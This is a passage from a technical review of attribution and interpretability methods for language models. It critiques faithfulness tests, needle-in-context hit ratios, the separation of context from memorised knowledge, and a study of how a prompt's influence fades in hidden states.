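where $m$ is the number of tokens. All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens. In the four-word example, the two sets of scores become identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, averaged over five datasets. On necessity, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on Llama and two on Mistral. In the curves that Huang and Chan discuss, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the model needed that much text for the task or whether the methods had ranked the top words badly.

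They also introduced their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which had the best average necessity score on both models. On Llama, its lead came entirely from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.40. Without that dataset, its average would be 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for plain attention. The researchers chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset with the same measures they used to evaluate it.

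### Needles in long contexts

Some tests avoid deletion by planting the relevant text, so that the researcher knows where it is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, which they presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated essays and asked for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured how much of the total attribution fell on the relevant text:

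$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score of system prompt, hidden sentence and question}}{\text{score of all tokens}}$$

They tested seven existing methods. The table gives hit ratios in percent for four of them, for a baseline that scores every token equally, and for ABO, the method Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy.

| Method | LLaMA-2 7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
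|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient length | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, all existing methods put more than 90% of their total score on irrelevant text. In an AT2 example, much of the score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the". Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution collapses as contexts grow.

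The hit ratio would fall as the context grows even if a method remained equally good at telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Suppose a prompt has 72 relevant tokens and each scores ten times as high as an irrelevant token. The hit ratio is 44% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 7% in one of 10,000. With Mistral, AT2 improved relative to a baseline that scores all tokens equally, from 2.8 times the baseline's hit ratio at 1,000 tokens to 7.8 times at 10,000. The falling hit ratio matters less to a user who looks only at the highest-scoring tokens than to one who adds up the scores of long passages, because many small errors can add up to more than the hidden sentence's score.

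ABO adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to the attention that every head in every layer pays to token $i$, before softmax turns these values into weights. It then searches for the numbers that minimize

$$-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards making the answer more likely. The second penalizes raising attention, where $\sigma$ maps each number to between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The attribution scores come from the final numbers.

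ABO's hit ratio was about two to three times AT2's, but at 10,000 tokens ABO still put about 85% of its score on irrelevant text. Part of ABO's advantage may come from the penalty, which favors sparse scores. Squaring the scores in the example above would raise the hit ratio at 10,000 tokens from 7% to 42% without changing the ranking, so the test has the same bias that Huang and Chan found in soft tests.

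A second experiment compared rankings directly by deleting the lowest-scoring tokens from documents and asking Qwen3-14B questions about the documents. With half of the tokens left, the model answered 81.7% correctly using ABO and 81.2% using AT2. With 5% left, it answered 51.2% correctly using ABO and 36.2% using AT2. ABO seems better at finding the few most useful tokens, but it needs a separate optimization for each output, and its results vary between runs. It also finds tokens that would support the answer if the model attended to them more, which may not be the tokens the model relied on.

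The needle test assumes that the filler doesn't affect the answer, but *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs reduced performance on math, question answering and coding by 13.9% to 85%, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. The assumption is safer for simple retrieval, where *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* found that visible neutral filler did no harm at 32,000 tokens. Even then, a nonzero attribution score on the filler may be correct, because filler can change the probability of an answer without making it wrong.

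### What planted evidence can show

A planted-evidence test depends on proof that the model used the evidence. Bastings and colleagues provided that proof by training the model themselves. They added invented tokens to some of the training texts and labeled those texts according to the tokens. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

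They then ran two checks on new texts containing the planted tokens. Models trained on data with these tokens classified at least 99.7% of the texts correctly, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions. To score an attribution method, the researchers measured how many of its top $k$ tokens were planted, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens, and how far down its ranking the last planted token appeared.

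This test can prove that a method misses evidence the model is known to have used. Some popular methods failed it even with simple shortcuts, and details such as whether the gradient was computed from a logit or a probability could change the result. Passing is weaker evidence that a method is right, because a planted token decides the label by itself or with one other token, whereas an ordinary answer may depend a little on many words. The ranking of methods also may not apply to models that generate text, since the models tested were BERT and an older recurrent network, both classifying short or medium-length texts.

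Researchers can also use cases with known answers to check faithfulness metrics themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measured how often such metrics score a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, and found that they often did no better than chance. The explanations were written in words, so the result doesn't apply directly to token scores.

Retraining a large language model for every test is rarely practical, so researchers usually plant evidence in the prompt. A password linked to an invented name like "Hagazin" is useful because the model can't know it from training. The science questions in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* lack this safeguard. But a test with invented facts can't show how a method handles familiar ones. Trinh and colleagues argue that top-$k$ drop and LDS can't show this either, because deleting a sentence may change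 nothing if the model already knows what it says.

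## When the model already knows what the context says

A passage can get a low attribution score because it is irrelevant or because the model already learned its content in training. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a passage of software documentation correctly states that `df.append()` works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library for handling data, but the model may have already learned this. If so, deleting the passage would barely change the answer's probability, and the passage could score as low as one about an unrelated command. A system that drops low-scoring passages could therefore discard the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

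When the model already knows a fact stated in the context, the problem is the same as when two sentences state that fact, except that the second copy is in the model's weights. Deleting text from the context can't remove that copy. Shapley values over passages don't help either, because the weights are the same for every subset of passages.

### Planting knowledge by fine-tuning

Developers rarely publish exactly what their models were trained on, so Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a known collection of cybersecurity texts. They also built WMDP-Cyber++, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions with six passages each. Three of the passages come from the fine-tuning texts and three from a separate collection left out of the fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose the most relevant passages from each collection and joined the six, in shuffled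 order, into one readable document.

The fine-tuning had a large effect. Without any context, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Trinh and colleagues then applied ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM to the models before and after fine-tuning. On the original models, they computed their combined score for how sufficient and necessary the top-ranked passages were.

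Their measure of ranking stability compares the order of the passages before and after fine-tuning. It checks whether the two rankings share the same top passage, then how far their top two overlap, then their top three, and so on. Each step counts half as much as the one before:

$$\text{stability} = \sum_{d=1}^{6} \frac{1}{2^d} \cdot \frac{\text{number of passages in both top-}d\text{ lists}}{d}$$

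Identical rankings score about 1, and two random orderings of six passages score about a third on average. Differences near the top lower the score sharply. Swapping only the first two passages reduces it to about 0.5.

The table shows stability and the combined score for the top three passages.

| Method | LLaMA3-8B: stability | Combined | Qwen3-8B: stability | Combined | Qwen3-32B: stability | Combined |
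|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

Stability ranged from 0.34, close to random, to 0.56. TracLLM was best at finding useful passages in seven of nine settings (three models, each with the top one, two or three passages), but its rankings were among the least stable. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the context. They did not compare these results with models fine-tuned on unrelated text, so part of the reordering may come from any change to the weights, regardless of what the model learned.

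They also tested whether the scores could sort passages by source. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as new if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score, and as known otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also depended on how well the fine-tuned model could produce the answer without context. Both rules assume that removing a known passage has little effect. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and other cutoffs did no better.

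This result is not very surprising, because the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context and the original model could not. The fine-tuned model therefore doesn't need the new passages either, so both kinds of passage should get low scores. The paper also describes these questions and answers as drawn from the training set. If they were, the model may have memorized the answers rather than the content of the passages. The rules also have no category for irrelevant text, so they tend to label an irrelevant new passage as known. The experiment shows that these scores don't reveal whether a passage was in the training data, but they may still correctly measure what the output depended on.

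### Why the standard tests looked good

The same methods seemed to work well on standard tests. ContextCite's LDS, which measures how well scores predict the effects of random deletions, was between 0.77 and 0.97 for the three models on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. LDS and the top-$k$ drop can't detect the problem because they compare a model's scores with the effects of deletions in the same model. If deleting a passage the model already knows changes little, a score near zero counts as accurate.

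The LDS figures come from ordinary datasets, not WMDP-Cyber++, so they aren't evidence that the same scores pass one test and fail another. But the reasoning still applies to any test that only deletes text. After fine-tuning, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell, as they should if the model needed the passages less. TokenShapley's scores, which come from comparing hidden states, changed only slightly.

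### Whether a near-zero score is a mistake

A near-zero score can be correct if the question is causal, that is, whether the response would have been less likely without the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted ContextCite to find the parts of the context that led to a statement. They write that when a model answers from its training, the method should attribute the statement to no part of the context.

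Trinh and colleagues ask whether the passage contains knowledge that supports a correct answer. They want a supporting passage to score highly whether or not the model already has that knowledge, so they count a change in ranking after fine-tuning as a fault.

The requirement that a score stay the same when a model learns something fits corroboration better than causation. Worledge and colleagues note that a corroborative source still supports an output if a different model produces it. A causal effect, however, depends on the particular model. Trinh and colleagues say they are measuring contribution, but a score that meets this requirement can't measure how much a model depends on the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues have the better argument on the causal question.

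Trinh and colleagues are right about the practical risk, though. Someone checking the pandas answer needs the documentation even if the model would have given the same answer without it, so a low causal score is a poor reason to hide the passage from them.

Neither question settles which source the model actually used. A model may read a fact from a passage even though it could have recalled it, and deleting the passage would still change almost nothing. Having a model with and without the planted knowledge allows a fairer division of credit, because training can then count as one of the sources. Suppose the probability of the right answer is as follows:

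| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.88 | 0.92 |

For the fine-tuned model, deleting the passage lowers the probability by only 0.04. The Shapley value divides the total gain of 0.62 into 0.32 for the passage and 0.30 for the fine-tuning. This calculation requires a copy of the model that lacks the relevant knowledge, which few users have. It also doesn't show which source the model used in a given answer.

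### Comparing hidden states with and without the passage

Some researchers look for the source in the model's hidden states. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, start from the case where memory and the passage agree, so that the output alone can't show which one the model used. They run the model with and without a document in its context and subtract the hidden states at the last token. They then reduce the difference at each layer $\ell$ to one number:

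$$s_\ell = \big(h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}\big) \cdot v_\ell$$

Here $v_\ell$ is the direction in which these differences vary most across documents. A simple classifier uses the numbers from 10 to 23 layers, along with a few measures of how the output changed, to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

Yu and colleagues tested this on nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 250 Wikipedia passages for each. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods that use only the probability of the document's text. On book excerpts, the hidden-state numbers gave an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97 for three models.

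These results may reflect differences between the texts rather than the model's memory. The Wikipedia passages come from WikiMIA, a dataset that uses older articles about events as training documents and newer ones as documents outside the training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) gives the dates as before 2017 and after the start of 2023. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a classifier on word counts alone, without a language model. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on the book dataset. On WikiMIA, years such as "2014" and "2023" were among the most useful words. A passage about 2014 will also produce different hidden states from one about 2023, whether or not the model has seen either. Yu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their test with passages on similar topics, but those passages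 can still differ in date.

On another dataset, MIMIR, their detector scored between 0.48 and 0.55. They attribute this failure to MIMIR taking its training documents and its other documents from different collections. But Duan, Suri and colleagues, who built MIMIR, took the training documents from the training portion of the Pile, a large public text collection, and the others from its test portion (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). Different collections should also make the two groups easier to tell apart. Meeus and colleagues found that word counts were close to chance on most of a moderately filtered version of MIMIR. The hidden-state detector therefore succeeded and failed on largely the same datasets as word counts.

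The failure on MIMIR could also be due to its labels, which describe models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia, and may be wrong for the models that Yu and colleagues tested. If they are wrong, even a good detector would score at chance. The successful results on WikiMIA and the books would still be in doubt.

Yu and colleagues' detector finds average differences between groups of documents, and they note that it doesn't identify the source of an individual answer. A model that could recall a document from its training data may still read it from the context, and a document from outside the training data may resemble something the model learned. A model that shows no difference could still be relying on memory. Yu and colleagues call for experiments in which the researcher controls the source.

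### Training a classifier on known sources

The AttriWiki dataset uses that kind of control. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, chose names from Wikipedia passages and used three kinds of prompt to test whether a model could produce each name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; if it couldn't, they left the name in so that the model had to take it from the passage. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input, to tell the two cases apart.

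They did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with roughly 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each. A linear probe that used the first generated token and combined all layers had an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains only part of the result.

The probe also transferred to other questions. It was right at least 92% of the time on SQuAD, where the model had to read the answer from a passage, and on WebQuestions, which has no passages. A probe could pass both tests by detecting only whether a passage was present. To check this, Brink and colleagues paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, and the probe still labeled 92% of the answers as recalled. Its score fell to 0.72 when the irrelevant passage contained the answer's exact words, so it seems to respond partly to matching text.

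When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe labeled 87.1% of the answers as read from the passage. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that the models tend to use the context when either source would be enough. But every example used to train the probe had only one available source, and the correct labels for cases with two are unknown. The probe may be detecting that a relevant passage contains the answer, whether or not the model used it.

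When Abbas and colleagues replaced dates with false ones, most answers likewise followed the passage. The share of answers that came from memory rose with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the false date and the date from memory, and disputed the source.

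Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to identify the source without rewriting passages. Their best signal compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the context. It averaged an AUC of 0.79, better than leave-one-out, but most of the useful information came from the prediction without the context. They conclude that the signal measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

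Probes have a similar problem. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that a pattern in the hidden states may predict whether the model answers from context or memory, and that changing the pattern may change the answer, even if the model doesn't normally use it to choose. To test for normal use, the paper takes prompts whose context contradicts the model's memory and attributes the context's claim to either a high or a low authority. It then swaps the hidden-state values along the pattern between the two versions and checks whether the model switches between context and memory.

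## How a prompt's trace fades in the hidden state

A prompt can also lose influence because more text follows it. An instruction given before a long response stays in the context window, but later hidden states may carry less and less of it. In October 2026, Xiang, an independent researcher, measured how fast this happens in small open models and proved a limit on how slowly it can happen in the long run.

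### Measuring the trace

Xiang uses teacher forcing to measure the prompt offset. For prompts $x$ and $x'$ followed by the same continuation $c$, the offset at layer $l$ after $t$ tokens of the continuation is

$$\Delta_l(t; c) = h_l(x'c,\ t) - h_l(xc,\ t)$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state, averaged over a window of 16 tokens.

Hidden states also vary with the text that follows the prompt, and a small offset can be lost in this variation. Xiang therefore repeats the comparison with several continuations and calculates a signal and a noise level:

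$$S_l(t) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(\text{mean}_c\, \Delta_{l,j})^2}{\sigma_{l,j}^2}, \qquad N_l(t) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\text{variance}_c\, h_{l,j}}{\sigma_{l,j}^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state, and the mean and variance are over the continuations. Dividing by $\sigma_{l,j}$, the standard deviation of entry $j$ across continuations in the first window, puts all entries on the same scale.

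The signal includes only the part of the offset that stays the same whatever text follows. Suppose changing "raining" to "snowing" in the prompt raises one entry of the hidden state by 3 with one continuation and by 1 with another. The average is 2, which counts toward the signal. If the change instead raises the entry by 3 with one continuation and lowers it by 3 with the other, the average is 0 and adds nothing to the signal, even though the prompt affected the state both times.

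With only eight continuations per pair, random differences do not cancel completely, and squaring what remains always gives a positive number. This would make the trace seem to last longer than it does, because the true signal is small late in a text. Xiang avoids this for most results by multiplying offsets from different continuations, so that the random parts cancel on average.

The final step is to fit power laws to the two measures:

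$$S_l(t) \propto t^{-2\alpha}, \qquad N_l(t) \propto t^{-2\beta}$$

The signal is the square of the trace's size, so the trace shrinks as $t^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the trace halves each time the text doubles in length, and if $\alpha$ is 0.5, it halves each time the text quadruples in length. The noise hardly changed in any model except an untrained Qwen2.5, so $\alpha$ alone usually describes how fast the prompt becomes harder to detect. The trace almost surely never reaches exactly zero, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts give different states.

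Xiang used two sets of prompts. The first had 20 hand-written openings, such as "It was raining in Paris today", and four variants of each: one with a single word changed, a paraphrase, a translation and a rewrite in the style of a news agency. The second had 400 pairs, split equally among Wikipedia sentences paired with a copy in which one word was replaced, pairs of paraphrases, English sentences paired with their French translations, and pairs of unrelated sentences. The continuations were Wikipedia passages unconnected to the prompts.

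Xiang measured Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion. For all but the largest, Xiang also measured a version with random, untrained weights.

### How fast the trace fades

The table gives $\alpha$ for the second set of prompts, averaged over the four kinds of pair. The texts were up to 1,024 tokens long for Pythia and 2,048 for Qwen2.5.

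| Model | First layer | Third layer | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

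Beyond the first two layers, $\alpha$ is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training makes the trace fade faster. With the last-layer values of $\alpha$ in Pythia-160m, making the text 64 times as long shrinks the trace about 16-fold in the trained model and 4.5-fold in the untrained one.

The trace fades at nearly the same rate whether two prompts are unrelated or differ in one word. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, $\alpha$ was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a single changed word. A bigger difference between prompts leaves a bigger trace, which shrinks by the same proportion but can remain detectable for much longer. At these rates, a trace that starts ten times as large needs about 27 times as much text to shrink to the same size.

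Xiang predicted that the rate would depend on the architecture and prompt length but not on how the prompts differ. Untrained Pythia-160m fits this well, with all four kinds of prompt pair between 0.33 and 0.37 in the last layer. After training, paraphrases faded more slowly, at 0.59, so the prediction holds only roughly.

Part of the measured fading is a change in direction. A second measure squares each offset before averaging, so it also counts offsets that point in different directions after different texts. In the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m, its exponent was 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for the signal. The hidden states therefore keep somewhat more of the prompt than $\alpha$ suggests. The form of this extra information depends on the text in between, but the model might still be able to use it.

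The text that follows the prompt affects the rate only in trained models. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the continuations, $\alpha$ fell by 0.09 to 0.18 in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-1b but changed by no more than 0.01 in untrained Pythia-160m. This may be because coherent text gives the deeper layers of a trained model recent material to attend to instead of the prompt, but this explanation is untested.

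These continuations were unrelated to the prompts, so the trace may have faded faster than in a real response, which usually stays on the prompt's subject. In a preliminary run, text the model generated from the prompt gave exponents within 0.1 of those for human-written text, so the difference may be small.

A single exponent can also hide changes in how fast the trace fades. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trace faded more slowly in every layer between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, with an exponent of only 0.23 to 0.57. Xiang ruled out estimation error, attention sinks that differ between the two prompts, and the structure of the documents as causes. In the first layer, the attention that later tokens paid to the prompt swung about 30% above and below its long-run trend as the distance grew, and the trace followed these swings. It would therefore be unsafe to extrapolate from these measurements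 to the hundreds of thousands of tokens that current models accept.

### Dilution and relay

The trace shrinks because of attention dilution. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens gets $P/(P+t)$ of it after $t$ further tokens. A 20-token prompt gets 20% of the attention after 80 further tokens and 1% after 1,980.

In a model with even attention, dilution alone explains how the trace fades in the first layer. The continuation tokens are the same in both runs, so they have no trace of the prompt to pass on, and a position can pick up the difference only by attending to the prompt itself. The trace in the first layer of untrained Pythia follows the formula closely. Its exponent is 0.73 rather than 1 because the prompt's share of attention falls slowly at first, while the continuation is still short compared with the prompt.

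From the second layer on, a position can also pick up the trace by relay, from continuation tokens that absorbed it one layer earlier. Xiang describes this with a simplified model in which attention is perfectly even:

$$\delta_l(i) = \delta_{l-1}(i) + \frac{g_l}{P+i}\Big(P + \sum_{j=1}^{i} \delta_{l-1}(j)\Big), \qquad \delta_0 = 0$$

Here $\delta_l(i)$ is the size of the trace at the $i$-th continuation token after layer $l$, and $g_l$ is how strongly the layer passes on what it reads. The first term is the trace already at that position. Inside the brackets, $P$ stands for the prompt and the sum for the traces in the continuation. With a 20-token prompt and $g_l = 1$, the first two layers look like this:

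| | After 80 tokens | After 1,980 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: total trace | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Layer 2: part read directly from the prompt | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Layer 2: part relayed by the continuation | 0.32 | 0.046 |
| Layer 2: total trace | 0.72 | 0.066 |

The direct part falls 20-fold but the relayed part only 7-fold, because a growing number of continuation tokens hold a little of the trace. Each layer adds another round of relay, so the trace fades more slowly in deeper layers, as it does in the untrained models.

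With one adjustable value of $g_l$ per layer, this model closely reproduces the measured curves for all 15 layers that Xiang fitted in untrained Pythia-1b. It does not fit the first layers of untrained Qwen2.5, probably because Qwen2.5's feed-forward block transforms what the attention block has just added, while Pythia's two blocks run in parallel.

### A limit on how slowly the trace can fade

For a transformer with $L$ layers, Xiang proves that the trace in the last layer can't exceed

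$$\delta_L(t) \le C\, \frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the model's weights but not on the prompt's length or the amount of text. For very long texts this is proportional to $P(\log t)^{L-1}/t$. The logarithm grows much more slowly than $t$, so the bound eventually goes to zero. The proof has four steps:

1. The model rescales its hidden states to a standard size before computing attention scores, which keeps the scores between some limits $-B$ and $B$. No token can then get more than $e^{2B}$ times an even share of the attention, so the prompt as a whole gets at most $e^{2B}P/t$.
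2. The trace at a position after one layer comes from the trace already there, the average trace over the continuation so far, and the prompt itself. Let $\bar\delta_{l-1}(i)$ be that average over the first $i$ continuation tokens. With constants $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ that depend on the weights,

$$\delta_l(i) \le K_3\,\frac{P}{i} + K_2\,\bar\delta_{l-1}(i) + K_1\,\delta_{l-1}(i)$$

3. Before the first layer the continuation carries no trace, so after it the trace is at most $K_3P/i$.
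4. In the next layer, the relay term averages these values. The average of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots, \tfrac1i$ is about $(\ln i)/i$, so relay adds one factor of the logarithm. The same happens in each later layer, which gives $L-1$ factors in total.

The second step assumes that the vectors the model rescales never come close to zero length, since rescaling a tiny vector would magnify tiny differences. Xiang checked this on the measured texts but can't guarantee it for others. The proof also doesn't cover models whose attention reaches back only a fixed distance, or those that raise attention scores as the context grows. For the models it covers, the rate can't be improved in general, because the prompt's trace fades at exactly this rate in the simplified relay model.

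At the text lengths used in the experiments, however, the bound is too loose to be useful. For a 12-layer model, a 20-token prompt and 1,000 tokens of text, it is about two trillion even with $C$ set to 1, far larger than the norm of any hidden state, and the real constant is much larger than 1.

One reason is that trained attention is very uneven. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the typical gap between the highest and lowest attention scores is 17 to 18, so one token can get more than 20 million times the weight of another. Xiang estimates that the bound becomes informative only when $t$ is far larger than the prompt length times this ratio, which is about 480 million tokens for a 20-token prompt. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7.

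The theorem also implies that two prompts followed by the same text eventually give almost the same next-token distribution. Their total effect on a long response can still be large. If the effect on each token is proportional to $1/t$, then the total effect on tokens 1,001 to 2,000 is about the same as on tokens 101 to 200, and each further doubling of the text adds about the same amount.

### Direct and relayed traces during training

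The simplified model describes untrained networks, so it can't explain why the trace fades faster after training. To find out, Xiang split what each attention block adds into a direct part, which comes from the prompt tokens, and a relayed part, which comes from the continuation. The table shows the results for the last layer of Pythia-160m at three stages of training. The relayed share is the fraction of the squared trace at the end of the text that comes from the relayed part.

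| Training step | $\alpha$, direct part | $\alpha$, relayed part | $\alpha$, whole trace | Relayed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 97% |
| 512 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 53% |

Before training, almost all of the prompt's trace late in the text is relayed, and this relayed part hardly fades. By step 512, the relayed part fades as the text gets longer, and the direct part fades faster than it did before training.

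In the final row, the whole trace fades faster than either part because the two parts point in partly opposite directions. For example, if the direct part falls from 10 to 5 and the relayed part goes from −8 to −4.5, each loses about half its size, but their sum loses three quarters, falling from 2 to 0.5.

Xiang concludes that training suppresses relay within about one billion tokens. The results at step 512 support this, but the results for the finished model are less clear, because its relayed part fades more slowly than at step 512. Xiang considers only the sum reliable for the finished model, so the split doesn't establish how much relay contributes there.

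The timing of the change is clearer. In the last layer, $\alpha$ rose from 0.41 at step 128 to 0.52 at step 256 and 0.68 at step 512 (roughly 0.3 to 1 billion training tokens). Over the same steps, heads beyond the first layer stopped spreading their attention evenly. The first layer kept its untrained exponent until step 1,000. Attention sinks also appeared only after step 1,000, so they can't have started the faster fading. These results all come from Pythia-160m, the only model Xiang followed through training.

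### Boosting attention to the prompt

If dilution causes the fading, then giving the prompt back its share of attention should stop it. Xiang tested this by raising the attention score of the prompt tokens by

$$s \,\log\frac{n}{P}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens so far and $s$ sets the strength. Raising a score by $\log k$ multiplies the token's weight by $k$ before softmax makes the weights add up to one. With even attention and full strength ($s = 1$), a 20-token prompt would have 56% of the attention at 100 tokens and 50% at 2,000, where it would otherwise fall from 20% to 1%.

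As a placebo, Xiang applied the same boost to an equally long stretch of text at the start of the continuation. The table shows the results for trained Pythia-160m. The increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text measures the damage to the model's predictions.

| Strength | Prompt boost: $\alpha$, layer 6 | $\alpha$, layer 11 | Perplexity | Placebo: $\alpha$, layer 6 | $\alpha$, layer 11 | Perplexity |
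|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.65 | – | 0.56 | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.48 | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.34 | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The full boost nearly stopped the fading in layer 6 and slowed it greatly in layer 11. The placebo also slowed it, by about half as much in layer 6 and less than a third as much in layer 11. This is expected under relay, because the placebo boosts tokens that come right after the prompt and carry some of its information. The two boosts had different effects, so damage to the model can't explain the whole result.

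Xiang also fitted a separate boost for each head to keep its attention to the prompt from falling. In the trained model this made the trace grow slightly with distance, but perplexity rose by at least 140%, far too much for practical use.

From these tests, Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the boost adds more of the prompt as the text gets longer. That would offset almost any cause of fading, including heads having learned to ignore old text. The test does show that extra attention is enough to preserve the trace.

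Preserving the prompt's trace also made predictions worse, because the model was attending to prompts that had nothing to do with the Wikipedia passages. In a preliminary run with three hand-written openings, the full boost raised perplexity by 14% on human-written text but by only 8% on text the model had generated from the prompt. Some fading is therefore probably useful when the subject changes.

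A boost can also change what a model writes. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it generate 2,048 tokens. A half-strength boost raised the share of responses entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the larger model also wrote about the instruction itself in the second half of more responses, up from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler written after the story had ended, because the test forced the model to keep going.

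In eight-turn conversations with an English-speaking user, much weaker boosts increased the number that stayed in French from 25 of 32 to as many as 29, but this difference is too small to be conclusive. A constant boost of the same average strength worked about as well as one that grew with distance. The models seem to have benefited from more attention to the instruction in general rather than from a correction for dilution specifically.

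### What survives in the text and the output

A prompt continues to shape the response as its trace in the hidden state fades, because the generated text carries some of the prompt's effects forward. In Xiang's classifier test, the prompt's language was the only property still detectable after 512 tokens.

Responses can also switch languages partway through. For each opening, between 4 and 11 of the 32 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B did so, mostly to Chinese. After a switch, the recent text makes the model more likely to continue in the new language, just as it did with the original language before the switch.

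The negative results for the other properties are less certain. The classifier received only 32 tokens for Qwen2.5 and 8 for Pythia, and it used only word counts. A story that began in the snow may well mention snow again, but not necessarily in a given stretch of 8 tokens. A classifier given the entire response might detect details that this one missed.

Marklová and colleagues measured the prompt's effect on output probabilities in July 2026, using the same poems under different prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted an exponential curve to the average change in a token's probability when a request to write the poem became a request to rate it:

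$$y = 0.0427\, e^{-0.0083x} + 0.0016$$

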